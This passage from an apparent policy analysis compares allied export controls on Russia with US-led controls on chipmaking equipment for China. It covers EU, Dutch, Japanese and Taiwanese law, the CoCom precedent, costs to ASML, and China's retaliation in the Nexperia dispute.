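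The differences between 2014 and 2022 could therefore reflect either the scale of the attack or the threat of American controls. The EU's behaviour during 2014 is easier to interpret. Between June and the end of July, neither its trade with Russia nor the American legal threat changed much, but the downing of MH17 killed many Europeans, and the EU then agreed on measures it had put off for months. As in 2022, officials had already prepared options, so the shock hastened a decision they were ready to put into law.

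### Did CoCom have it easier?

In the *Texas National Security Review*, Lind and Mastanduno use CoCom to argue that the chip controls on China will weaken. They accept that both efforts share one great advantage, the dominance of the United States and its closest allies in the controlled technology. But they think conditions were better for CoCom in three other respects.

Nearly all CoCom members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and repeated crises reminded them of the danger of war. The United States and Japan worry about China, but the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from it, and South Korea and Taiwan fear provoking it. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom also met regularly and had rules that applied to all members at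 once. The United States now negotiates with one government at a time, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile.

Even with these advantages, CoCom failed to keep some militarily useful technology from the Soviets. During the détente of the 1970s, its members requested thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped them make more accurate missiles. In the 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg broke the rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

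Soviet agents stole much of the Western technology they could not buy. The US Defense Department estimated that the Soviet effort to acquire this technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno blame the Soviet Union's remaining backwardness mainly on central planning, which gave factory managers little reason to adopt new technology. Chinese companies are much better at using the technology they obtain.

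The article also quotes a former Biden administration official who said the Netherlands agreed to limit its chip equipment exports only "under significant duress". If so, the gaps in the Dutch controls are unsurprising, and the American threats influenced the talks well before Washington published its exemption for Dutch and Japanese equipment in December 2024.

The argument is persuasive about the allies' motives but less so about the consequences it says must follow. CoCom lasted until 1994, and a leaky system can still be useful. Lind and Mastanduno themselves cite the economist Philip Hanson, who thought CoCom had "probably" held back Soviet military development, and a US official who credited controls on electronics with contributing to a lead of two to five years. A lead of that length might be enough for Washington, whose stated aim for chips is to keep as large a lead as possible.

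Their prediction that controls always expand also fits some periods better than others. CoCom shortened its lists in 1954, and the allies ended the China differential three years later against American wishes. Lind and Mastanduno say the system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it covered a narrow range of military goods. This supports their advice to keep controls selective, but it also shows that allied resistance can shrink a list as well as break up a coalition.

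The technology also differs. CoCom had to control exports of machine tools, computers and many other goods by companies in more than a dozen countries. Only a few companies make the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and smugglers cannot easily hide a lithography machine or keep it running without its manufacturer's parts. Much of the article's evidence of Chinese evasion concerns chips, which are easier to hide. The AI model DeepSeek-R1, another of the article's examples, is weak evidence about allied discipline because its developers trained it on legally exported chips.

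Lind and Mastanduno count CoCom's institutions among its strengths, but they advise against building a successor. They are responding to Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, who proposed a new regime aimed at Russia, China and other authoritarian states. Lind and Mastanduno think a formal body would force governments to choose openly between the United States and China, and that some, perhaps including South Korea, would refuse to join. The United States might then impose its controls on them anyway. Informal talks avoid forcing that choice, but they let each partner decide how much to restrict, which is how the Dutch and Japanese controls came to differ from the American ones.

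## The law behind the two responses

The EU restricted exports to Russia under sanctions law, which let it single out a country, name buyers and ban services for all 27 members at once. The Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment under the EU's dual-use regulation, which leaves licensing to each member state. Japan used a single act for both sets of controls. Under these laws, the Dutch and Japanese governments could control exports of any machine they chose, but they had much less power over repairs and almost none over goods that foreign companies make abroad.

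### How the EU sanctioned Russia

EU sanctions take two steps. The member governments, meeting in the Council of the European Union, must first unanimously adopt a foreign policy decision. The Council then puts its trade measures into a regulation under Article 215 of the EU's founding treaty, on a joint proposal from the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief. *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/2878* (2023), a later round of Russia sanctions, cites a decision the Council adopted the same day. Regulations bind companies in every member state directly, so national parliaments do not have to pass their own laws.

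In February 2022 the EU could amend Regulation 833/2014, which had set out its main economic sanctions in summer 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea, instead of writing a new law. The list of goods was also largely ready, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022) defined dual-use goods as everything in Annex I of the dual-use regulation, the EU's existing common control list.

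Sanctions law also lets the EU restrict exports to specific buyers. In November 2026 the Council added 15 organisations linked to Russia's military industry to its list of buyers under stricter export restrictions, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). The Council removed another that had given credible assurances that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia. The EU has also listed companies in China and Hong Kong that supply the Russian military, so the law can apply to Chinese buyers when all the members agree on the reason.

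Any EU member can block a sanctions decision, and the decision lapses unless all members renew it. To restrict chip equipment exports to China through sanctions, the Dutch would have needed the agreement of 26 other governments, most of which had no such industry to protect but traded with China.

### What the dual-use regulation allows

Regulation 2021/821 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) governs ordinary exports of dual-use items and requires a licence for everything in Annex I. The government of the exporter's home country decides whether to grant one, so ASML applies to the Dutch authorities. Another member state that thinks a sale would harm its essential security interests can ask that government to refuse, but the resulting consultation is not binding. The EU does not process applications or prosecute violators. Allen and Goldston point out that a national government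 could therefore approve every application it received.

Two articles let governments control goods that are not in Annex I. Article 4 concerns how a buyer will use them. An exporter needs a licence if its government informs it that the goods may be intended for:

- weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them;
- military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported illegally.

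This list does not include making advanced chips. The EU's embargo on China probably does not trigger the second use, because it rests on a political declaration from 1989. The regulation counts only embargoes imposed by certain formal decisions, such as those of the Council or the UN Security Council.

Governments may also pass laws that require a licence when the exporter merely has grounds to suspect one of the three uses. By May 2026, 15 member states had passed such laws and Belgium had done so in part, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). The Netherlands was among the 11 that had not.

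Article 9 is much more useful for chip equipment because it lets a member state ban or license exports of any unlisted dual-use item "for reasons of public security" or human rights. The government must notify the Commission and the other members of its reasons, but it does not need their approval. On 31 May 2023, Spain adopted the first of the lists that the Commission published under this article, and the Netherlands followed on 23 June, according to the European Studies Unit's *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items*. Spain's list included quantum computers and some etching machines.

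Article 10 lets other members require a licence for items on such a list if they tell the exporter that they have security concerns about how the buyer would use them. In November 2023, for example, Dutch officials could have used it to require a licence for a Dutch company to sell a Chinese factory an etching machine of a type on the Spanish list, even though the Dutch list did not cover etching. Companies do not have to apply unless their own government warns them in this way, so one country's list does not automatically bind the rest. Article 10 also applies only after the Commission has published the list, which it did on 20 October 2023, seven weeks after the Dutch controls took effect.

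Under the regulation, controls on unlisted items may apply to "all or certain destinations". The Dutch could therefore have written a rule for China alone, but they chose a list that covers every country outside the EU, in keeping with what their trade minister called a country-neutral policy. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany's own restrictions could target a single country only through sanctions. That may be how Germany applies the law, but the regulation is more permissive.

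### Why repairs are harder to control

The regulation treats repairs, training and other technical assistance separately from goods. Under Article 8, a government can require a licence for them only if they may support one of the three uses in Article 4. Article 9, the basis of the Dutch equipment list, covers exports of goods, software and technology but not services. The Dutch therefore had a clear way to control lithography machines but no equally clear way to stop an engineer from repairing one. By contrast, the EU's Russia sanctions also ban technical assistance related to the forbidden goods.

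Dutch officials can still withhold parts and know-how. The common list exempts the minimum know-how needed to maintain a machine if a government licensed the machine's export. According to Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, the notes to the common list also apply to national lists. Read literally, the exemption does not cover an immersion machine that ASML shipped before such exports needed a licence, because the machine is now on the list and no government licensed its export. According to Allen and Goldston, the Dutch government allegedly refused to renew ASML's licence to service machines in China and supply parts for them, and this limit on the exemption might explain how it could do so.

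### Japan and Taiwan

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act dates from 1949, and the government tightened it after Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union came to light in 1987. Article 25 requires a licence to export listed technology, and Article 48 requires one for listed goods. The list includes the items that the international export control regimes have agreed to control, but the government can add other goods whose export it thinks would obstruct international peace and security.

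Japan used this power for chipmaking equipment in 2023. The trade ministry, METI, amended an ordinance that sets out the technical details of the list, so parliament did not have to vote.

For Russia, Japan also used another part of Article 48, which lets the cabinet require approval for exports when Japan is contributing to international efforts for peace. This power allowed it to ban exports of general-purpose goods to one country and sales to named Russian buyers. To use the same power against Chinese chipmakers, the government would have to present the restrictions as part of such an effort. That would be easier to justify alongside many other countries than alongside two, but whether the restrictions qualify is mainly a political judgement.

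METI also keeps a list of foreign organisations that it suspects of involvement with weapons of mass destruction. It added 42 names in January 2025 and was planning a similar list for military buyers, according to Allen and Goldston. Exporters must take particular care with listed organisations, but the list has a much narrower purpose than the American Entity List.

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act is more flexible. Under Article 13, the government keeps separate lists for different targets, including one for Russia and Belarus. China counts as a "restricted region" for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment. Taiwan also has its own list of restricted buyers. When Allen and Goldston wrote in March 2025, no ally had publicly restricted sales to named Chinese AI or chip companies, but Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list that June.

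### What the allies lack

The table compares legal powers, whether or not the governments have used them against China.

| Power | United States | EU dual-use law | EU sanctions law | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control goods outside the international lists | Yes | Yes, by national list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single out a country | Yes | Yes, though the Dutch list does not | Yes | Yes, as with Russia | Yes |
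| Publish a list of restricted buyers | Yes | No | Yes | For weapons risks and sanctions | Yes |
| Control services | Yes, including for advanced chips | Only for weapons-related uses | Yes | Mainly for weapons of mass destruction | No |
| Control goods that foreign companies make abroad | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The largest gap is in the last row. Washington can claim control over chips that a Malaysian factory makes on American machines, but the Netherlands cannot do the same for chips made on Dutch machines. EU sanctions bind European citizens and companies wherever they operate, but not a Malaysian company that sells its own products to Russia. Since December 2023 the EU has partly made up for this by requiring exporters of certain sensitive goods to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts with many foreign customers. A European company can sue a customer that breaks this term,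 but European customs officers still cannot stop the shipment abroad.

This gap affected the controls on Russia more than those on lithography. Russia was buying Western-designed chips made in dozens of Asian factories, whereas ASML ships its machines from the Netherlands, where Dutch law applies. For chip equipment, the gaps in controls on services and buyers matter more.

### Can the Dutch and Japanese act alone?

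Experts writing for CSIS disagree about whether the two governments can control items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. In *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026), Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter write that neither can do so unilaterally, and that joining a small group to control DUV lithography would take "intensive legislative input" in both countries. Allen and Goldston find that allies generally can control advanced chips and chipmaking equipment outside the international regimes.

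The law and the 2023 rules support Allen and Goldston. Article 9 exists for items that are not on the EU list, and the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree of 2008 refers to it. According to its full title, the Dutch order covers equipment not mentioned in Annex I. Japan cited its power under Article 48 when it announced controls on 23 types of equipment that no regime had agreed to control.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan needed new legislation. The Dutch trade minister signed an order, and Japan's METI amended an ordinance. Both countries have since extended their control lists in the same way.

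Benson and Linafelter's political argument is stronger. They note that both governments prefer to act through international bodies, partly because controls hurt important national companies. Their point about legislation is also stronger for the MATCH Act than for the existing lists. Its demands go well beyond listing machines, and a general ban on servicing Chinese factories would probably require the Netherlands to find a new legal basis or persuade the EU to adopt sanctions.

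Law can be a real obstacle, as it was in South Korea. Until August 2024, the country's Foreign Trade Act allowed the government to list only goods that the four main international regimes had agreed to control. An amendment added goods covered by "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could include an informal deal among a few countries. Seoul has still not adopted controls on chipmaking equipment like those of Japan and the Netherlands, so changing the law was not enough.

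Germany did not act on a similar request either. In March 2024 American officials reportedly asked it to block Zeiss from shipping optical components for chipmaking to China. German law lets the government restrict exports to protect the country's essential security interests, but the government was reluctant to use that law.

Legal procedure also does little to explain why the allies were so much slower on China. The EU adopted its Russia sanctions one day after the American rule, even though 27 governments had to agree. The Dutch government published its equipment order 266 days after the American chip rule, although the order needed only one minister's signature.

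### Deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement has continued some of its work despite Russia's veto. In December 2022 its members finished their first plenary meeting since 2019, after the pandemic had prevented the meetings in between. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported progress on updating the control lists, and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) said that members had updated them again.

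SIPRI describes these changes as incremental, however, and says that Russia vetoed several additions. Members can therefore still adjust a technical limit or reword an entry, but Russia can block the addition of the new technologies that its rivals most want to control.

American and European officials discussed the problem at a Trade and Technology Council meeting in January 2024. According to WorldECR (2024), they considered excluding Russia from the Arrangement or carrying on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one".

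Governments began putting similar controls into their own national laws. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands adopted new national controls in 2024, following Spain's lead. Spain's list had included quantum computers, electron microscopes and gate-all-around know-how since 2023, and Japan added all three in September 2024. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany's July 2024 additions, which included etching and wafer-inspection machines, were meant to align its controls with American ones.

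On 6 September 2024 the United States issued its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking technology, and let exporters send many of these items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The Russia exemption had followed the same principle, but it gave countries relief from American control over their own products, while the new rule made American goods easier for them to buy.

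The matching lists show that allies could coordinate without a treaty or Russia's consent. They are weaker evidence that allies would make costly sacrifices, because few companies were selling advanced quantum computers to anyone. Most of the lists also formally applied to all destinations, so governments did not have to name China.

### From national lists to an EU list

Separate national lists meant that, within the EU's single market, a company might need a licence for a product that a competitor in a neighbouring country could export freely. In May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, called for "one set of uniform EU controls", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). In April 2025 the European Commission issued a recommendation on coordinating the national lists, *Recomendación (UE) 2025/683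 de la Comisión* (2025), but recommendations do not bind governments.

The Commission found a stronger tool in Article 17 of the dual-use regulation, which lets it update the common list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the international regimes. Everyone had taken this to mean decisions the regimes adopted by consensus. But in January 2024, a Commission white paper suggested using the article for items that most members of a regime supported and a few had blocked, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*.

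On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission relied on that statement in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) to add items that the Arrangement had not agreed, including the first group of Dutch-controlled machines. This stretches the wording of Article 17, because the commitments came from EU members and not from the Arrangement. But the European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and the regulation took effect.

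The Commission did this again in 2026. The new list took effect on 20 November and added machines for cleaning single wafers, equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and more types of integrated circuit, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission's compilation of national controls still included lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Finland's list covers powerful chips of the kind used for AI.

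Allen and Goldston quote the Commission as saying that it lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform controls at EU level. Within months of their report, the Commission found a way to do so for items that all the members supported. Russia can no longer block such additions to the EU list, but a single EU member probably can, because the method depends on commitments from all 27. Each member state also still makes its own licensing decisions.

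### Proposals for a new regime

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed a new regime in which allied producers of advanced technology could agree on controls for purposes that the existing regimes hardly cover, such as keeping a technological lead over China or preventing human rights abuses. Russia would not be a member, so it would have no veto.

A new regime would also have a legal advantage. Many allied laws refer to international arrangements in defining what a government may control. If the EU's members joined the regime, Article 17 would give the Commission a much clearer basis for adding the agreed items to the common list. South Korea could likewise rely on its 2024 amendment. Ministers could tell Beijing that they were carrying out an international commitment, although Beijing would know that the commitment was aimed at China.

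Even if the members agreed on a list, they would need new domestic powers to control servicing, restrict sales to named chip companies or control goods made abroad, and some parliaments might refuse to grant them. A regime that required unanimity could also stall again whenever one member stood to lose too much trade.

The United States may now find it harder to negotiate such a regime than it would have in 2022. According to Benson and Linafelter, the Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. Many employees have left, including experts who negotiated earlier agreements.

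## Weighing the explanations

The Dutch and Japanese governments already had the legal power to restrict chipmaking equipment, so legal limits explain little of their delay. Other possible explanations are the cost to allies, fear of retaliation, the threat that allies saw, the purpose of the controls, the timing of consultation, American inconsistency and the number of countries needed. Cost and threat have the best evidence, but they are hard to tell apart because Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022, was a tiny customer for the allies' chip industries, while China was the largest.

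### The cost of matching

If cost decides what allies do, they should match controls on goods they sell little of to the target country and hold back on goods they sell a lot of to it. Chip sales fit this prediction well. Russia made less than 0.1 per cent of the world's chip purchases, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Sanctions on Russia* (2022). Fierce Electronics reported that chip companies sold $556 billion worth worldwide in 2021, including $192 billion to China. Russia's direct purchases from all suppliers therefore came to less than $0.56 billion, and China's were more than 340 times as large. Argus Media expected Taiwan's chip industry to suffer little from losing Russian sales.

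China is just as important to companies that make chipmaking equipment. It bought $49.3 billion of the $135.1 billion sold worldwide in 2025, or about 36 per cent, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). A Japanese equipment maker such as Tokyo Electron would have earned about that share of its revenue in China if its sales followed the world market. ASML earned 27 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China and about 16 per cent in the United States, according to Benson and Linafelter at CSIS. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* gives China's share as 33 per cent, but that figure excludes repairs and upgrades.

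The Netherlands faced both decisions, so its costs can be compared directly. Even if Dutch companies had supplied every chip that Russia bought, they would have given up less than $0.56 billion a year in sales. ASML sold €32.7 billion of goods and services in 2025, and China accounted for 27 per cent of that, or €8.8 billion. At its average gross margin of 52.8 per cent, losing all its Chinese sales would have cost ASML about €4.7 billion in gross profit, which is what it spent on research and development that year. This is an upper limit, because even the MATCH Act would let ASML sell older machines to many Chinese factories.

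The comparison understates what the allies lost by restricting exports to Russia, because those controls covered much more than chips. The $81.1 billion fall in the coalition's exports to Russia was many times what ASML earns in China. Even if export controls caused only part of it, the allies were clearly willing to give up a lot of trade. The losses were easier to bear politically because they were spread across many industries in dozens of countries. A strict Dutch control on lithography would mainly hurt one very large company and its suppliers, who have strong reason to lobby against it.

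The controls the Dutch did adopt left most of ASML's Chinese business intact. In 2024, the first full year of the Dutch list, China accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's machine sales, or about €8.9 billion, though some of those machines filled a backlog of earlier orders. China's spending on equipment from all suppliers fell by only 0.5 per cent in 2025. The Netherlands restricted the machines that worried Washington most and kept most of the trade, as would be expected if the cost explanation is right.

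Servicing fits the explanation less well. Machines account for about €8.1 billion of ASML's Chinese revenue, leaving roughly €0.7 billion for servicing and upgrades, or about 2 per cent of the company's total sales. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25 per cent of an allied company's income, but for ASML, 25 per cent is the share from servicing and upgrades worldwide. A ban on servicing would therefore cost ASML much less directly than a ban on machines. The indirect cost could be larger, since a Chinese factory has little reason to buy a machine that its maker is not allowed to repair.

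Cost did not stop Washington either. Benson's *Bargaining Chips* reports that Lam Research, an American toolmaker, expected the October 2022 rules to reduce its 2023 revenue by about $2.5 billion, or 14.5 per cent. KLA expected to lose nearly $900 million, and Applied Materials up to $550 million in a single quarter. The Dutch toolmaker ASMI said the new restrictions would affect 40 per cent of its sales in China. Those sales made up 16 per cent of its revenue, so about 6 per cent of its revenue was at risk. The US government accepted a larger proportional loss for Lam than ASMI expected. American officials evidently thought the controls would improve security more than Dutch officials did.

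More recent figures also count against a simple version of the cost explanation. In January 2026 ASML expected China to provide only about 20 per cent of its sales that year, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). In October Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reported that quarterly sales were €11.7 billion and that customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need. ASML had already planned to increase its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027. Losing its sales in China would probably have hurt the company less than at any time since the controls began, yet in November the Dutch government called the MATCH Act unacceptable.

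One possible reason is that new customers may not want the machines that ASML would otherwise sell to China. The AI boom has mainly raised demand for EUV machines, which China cannot buy. Demand for DUV machines outside China was slightly weaker in 2025 than ASML had expected. The Dutch government also objected to an American law dictating its export policy, and it might have done so even if ASML had nothing to lose.

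### Retaliation

Allies may also hold back because they expect China to punish them. SWP cited Canada as a precedent. After Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at American request, China arrested two Canadians instead of retaliating against the United States.

Russia could retaliate too, mainly by cutting off energy. The first sanctions largely spared its oil and gas exports, which kept down the cost to Europe and gave Russia less reason to stop deliveries. Russia still cut off gas to several European countries later in 2022, but the coalition held together and kept adding sanctions. Allies can therefore withstand severe retaliation once they have committed themselves, though some might not have joined in February if they had known what would happen to their gas supply.

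China's best-known retaliation against a US ally in the chip dispute concerned Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) traces the Nexperia dispute to December 2024, when the United States put the company's parent, Wingtech, on the Entity List. Nexperia could still buy American goods until September 2025, when Washington extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed one.

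The Dutch government then used Cold War-era emergency powers to take control of Nexperia. The company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, lost his post, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. The government denied acting because of American pressure, but court documents showed that Dutch officials had told Nexperia it might escape the American restrictions if it removed Zhang.

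China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips. More than 70 per cent of these chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging. Carmakers cannot easily replace them, because other chips have not passed the same reliability tests. By late October Volkswagen and Volvo had warned that they might have to close factories. Honda stopped production at plants in Mexico, according to Benson and Linafelter.

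Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed on a one-year truce. The United States reduced tariffs and suspended the ownership rule. China paused its export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and promised to curb the chemicals used to make fentanyl. On 1 November China announced that it would ease its restrictions on Nexperia. The Dutch government later gave up control of the company as a gesture of goodwill.

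The dispute shows that China can quickly hurt European industries that have nothing to do with advanced chips. It also shows that Washington can give in to the same pressure, since it suspended its own rule to get rare earths. That suspension left the Dutch in a damaging quarrel over a company that the American rule had helped cause.

Nexperia is weaker evidence about why the Dutch limited their equipment controls. China was retaliating for the seizure of a Chinese-owned company, more than two years after the Dutch list took effect. In 2022 and 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments could only guess how Beijing would respond. Their fear of retaliation was reasonable, and it fits the secrecy of their deal with Washington.

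Beijing has since made retaliation easier. In April 2026 it combined its export controls and its rules against foreign sanctions into a single framework, according to Benson and Linafelter. They add that each EU member still enforces its own export controls, so China could single out the Netherlands, whose advanced manufacturers depend on Chinese materials.

### An invasion and a long-term risk

Allies might also have acted faster against Russia because they saw the danger for themselves. SWP found that European officials regarded the Russian case as exceptional and hesitated to use the same tools elsewhere. Weinstein told a congressional commission in August 2022 that allies were unlikely to treat China the same way unless it invaded Taiwan.

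European governments did not see China as a similar danger when Washington issued its chip rule. Benson quotes Micky Adriaansens, then the Dutch economics minister, who warned that the Netherlands and the EU would lose "an important export partner" if restrictions were untargeted. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the United States has more at stake for its security in the rivalry with China than its partners do, while the partners have more trade to lose. Governments that agree about the facts can therefore still reach different decisions.

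If threat were the main cause, the partners nearest to China should have gone furthest. Some evidence supports this. Taiwan, which China threatens directly, has put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted buyers, and Japan's first list was broader than the Dutch one. But Japan's controls took effect only 40 days before the Dutch ones. Japan has also neither adopted a general control on servicing nor publicly restricted named Chinese chip companies, although it has much more to fear from a war over Taiwan.

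The EU's response to the downing of MH17 in 2014 is better evidence that a shock matters. No comparable shock has prompted controls on China. Chinese military planning may pose a greater danger in the long run than Russia's army does, but it does not force reluctant ministers to decide by a particular date.

### Purpose and commercial suspicion

Washington wanted to weaken Russia's army, which was fighting in Ukraine. With China, it wanted to keep a technological lead, a goal that has no obvious end point and is much harder to separate from commercial competition. Weinstein argued that controls work better when they have a clear purpose and allies take part.

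The two purposes were less distinct than this suggests. When President Biden announced the controls on Russia, he said they would "impair their ability to compete in the 21st-century economy", according to Barrett (2022). Allies joined anyway, so a broad economic aim does not by itself deter them. They have also adopted similar controls on quantum computers. Those controls are mainly meant to protect a long-term lead, though they cost the allies almost nothing.

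Suspicion of American motives may matter more than the controls' official purpose. American toolmakers compete directly with Dutch and Japanese ones. SWP therefore wanted Europe and its partners to stop the United States from deciding alone which goods to control, partly so that the rules would not disproportionately benefit American companies. The controls on Russia raised no similar worry, since American chipmakers had almost nothing to gain or lose there.

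The American chip industry's statements show the difference. On the day of the Russia rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association promised full compliance and said that Russia was not a significant customer. On the day of the China rule, it asked the government in its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) to work with other countries "to help level the playing field". For American toolmakers that had just lost their Chinese customers, this meant stopping foreign competitors from selling to China too.

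This does not show that Washington designed the controls for commercial gain. The October 2022 rules hurt American toolmakers first and gave Dutch and Japanese companies a chance to take over their sales. A government that mainly wanted to help its own industry is unlikely to have started that way. The commercial motive is clearer in the later pressure on allies to adopt matching controls, and American sales of Nvidia chips to China have since made suspicion of that motive harder to dismiss.

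### Consultation and agreement

The Biden administration spent months courting its allies before it announced the chip rule in October 2022, but failed to win their support, according to Benson. The chip rule therefore also followed talks, though critics often contrast its sudden announcement with the careful talks before the Russia rule. Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the United States was willing to go it alone "as a down payment" and show that it had "skin in the game" while the talks continued.

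The lack of an agreement was therefore partly a result of the allies' reluctance, so it cannot fully explain that reluctance. Estevez's approach may even have helped. By accepting losses first, Washington could show it was not asking allies for a sacrifice it had avoided itself. But it also gave up some leverage, because Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling while their governments negotiated. Some companies thought the American controls might stop working within a year and a half if no allies joined.

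Two differences between the early 2022 talks with Europe and the talks about China mattered more than their timing. American officials offered Europe an exemption in return for similar controls, and the Russian troops on Ukraine's border created a deadline. The talks about China had no comparable offer and no deadline.

More talks have not closed the remaining gaps. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that in the first months of Trump's second term, American officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from maintaining machines in Chinese factories. Neither government had adopted a general control on such work by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk describes the MATCH Act as Congress's response to years of cooperative negotiation that achieved little. That understates what the three rounds of Dutch and Japanese controls achieved, but it fairly describes the talks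 on servicing.

Consultation seems to affect how well allies cooperate more than whether they cooperate. Dutch officials learned of the ownership rule before it took effect, but according to Tan, American officials presented it more as a threat to force the removal of Nexperia's chief executive than as an attempt to coordinate. The notice gave the Dutch time to react but no influence over the rule.

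### American consistency

Allies have less reason to give up sales to China if Washington might later let American companies make those sales. The Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself that summer. In December Trump agreed to let the company sell the more powerful H200 as well, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy accordingly.

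Tan thinks allies learned from the H200 decision that burden-sharing was a "one-way street". The Netherlands had given up, at considerable cost, selling China the ASML EUV machines needed to make the H200, and an American company is now allowed to sell China the chips made with them. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, likewise argues that disagreements within the administration over the H20 created doubt about its commitment to restricting China's access to technology.

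The policy may be coherent, since the United States could allow chip sales to China to keep it dependent on American suppliers while denying it the machines to make its own. But the United States lets Nvidia earn money in China and asks ASML to forgo it, so the Dutch still have reason to object.

These reversals cannot have caused the original delay, because the Dutch and Japanese controls had already taken effect in 2023. The reversals could still have made the controls less durable, but there is little sign of this so far. The EU added chipmaking equipment to its common list in November 2025, after the H20 reversal, and again in November 2026, after the H200 decision. Tan predicts that allies will eventually stop cooperating if they bear the costs of American decisions without being consulted. They have not stopped yet, though they have resisted doing more.

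Washington has also given allies few new controls to match. According to ChinaTalk, the US has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that because American and Chinese companies dominate AI infrastructure, controls on it work only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. Allied controls could outlast a change of policy in Washington, but Dutch and Japanese voters would ask why their companies should lose sales for an aim the US had dropped.

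Disputes over other matters have made cooperation harder to defend. The United States has imposed steep tariffs on its European allies, and Trump has threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. Benson and Linafelter think such threats have turned domestic politics in the partner countries against legally binding cooperation. ChinaTalk, by contrast, argues that allies who put up with the threats over Greenland are unlikely to break with Washington over a few export rules. But the MATCH Act would need allied customs officers, licensing staff and ministers to enforce restrictions they did not choose, and a resentful government can enforce them badly without breaking with Washington.

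### How many countries a control needs

Counting governments makes the difference between the two cases look larger than it was. Thirty-eight governments joined the United States against Russia, and only two joined it in restricting chipmaking equipment for China. But the coalition supplied only about half of Russia's imports, and China was free to supply much of the rest. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the world's chipmaking equipment. If those three matched their controls completely, they would control a larger share of the equipment China needs than the whole coalition controlled of the imports Russia needed.

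This is why ITIF (2025) prefers coordinated controls on equipment to broad restrictions on chips. It says equipment is easier to control than the chips made with it.

A small group should also find it easier to agree, but each member has more leverage. The coalition against Russia would have lost little if New Zealand had stayed out, so New Zealand could not have demanded much for joining. Without the Netherlands, the controls on lithography sales to China would be nearly useless. The Dutch government can therefore bargain over every machine and every repair, and Beijing knows which government to pressure.

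The number of countries needed cannot explain why the same governments moved faster on Russia than on China. Japan and the Netherlands acted on Russia within a day of the American rule, but took months even to announce their controls on equipment for China.

### Paying for the losses

Park wants Washington to recognise that its AI controls cost some allies much more than others, and to offset those costs so that they keep cooperating. He notes that Japan's controls were controversial in Tokyo because Japanese companies relied heavily on Chinese customers and feared retaliation. Before the first Dutch and Japanese lists, Benson similarly expected allies to want money as well as political cover for joining.

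Better market access could serve as the offset instead of a payment. In its advice to South Korea, ITIF argues that a trusted partner would gain better access to allied markets, which would gradually make up for lost exports to China. The AI boom has already made up for some of ASML's lost exports without any American policy. Washington could help further by favouring allied suppliers in the factories it subsidises, or by exempting their products from tariffs. At present it is doing nearly the opposite to South Korea by threatening tariffs and refusing licences.

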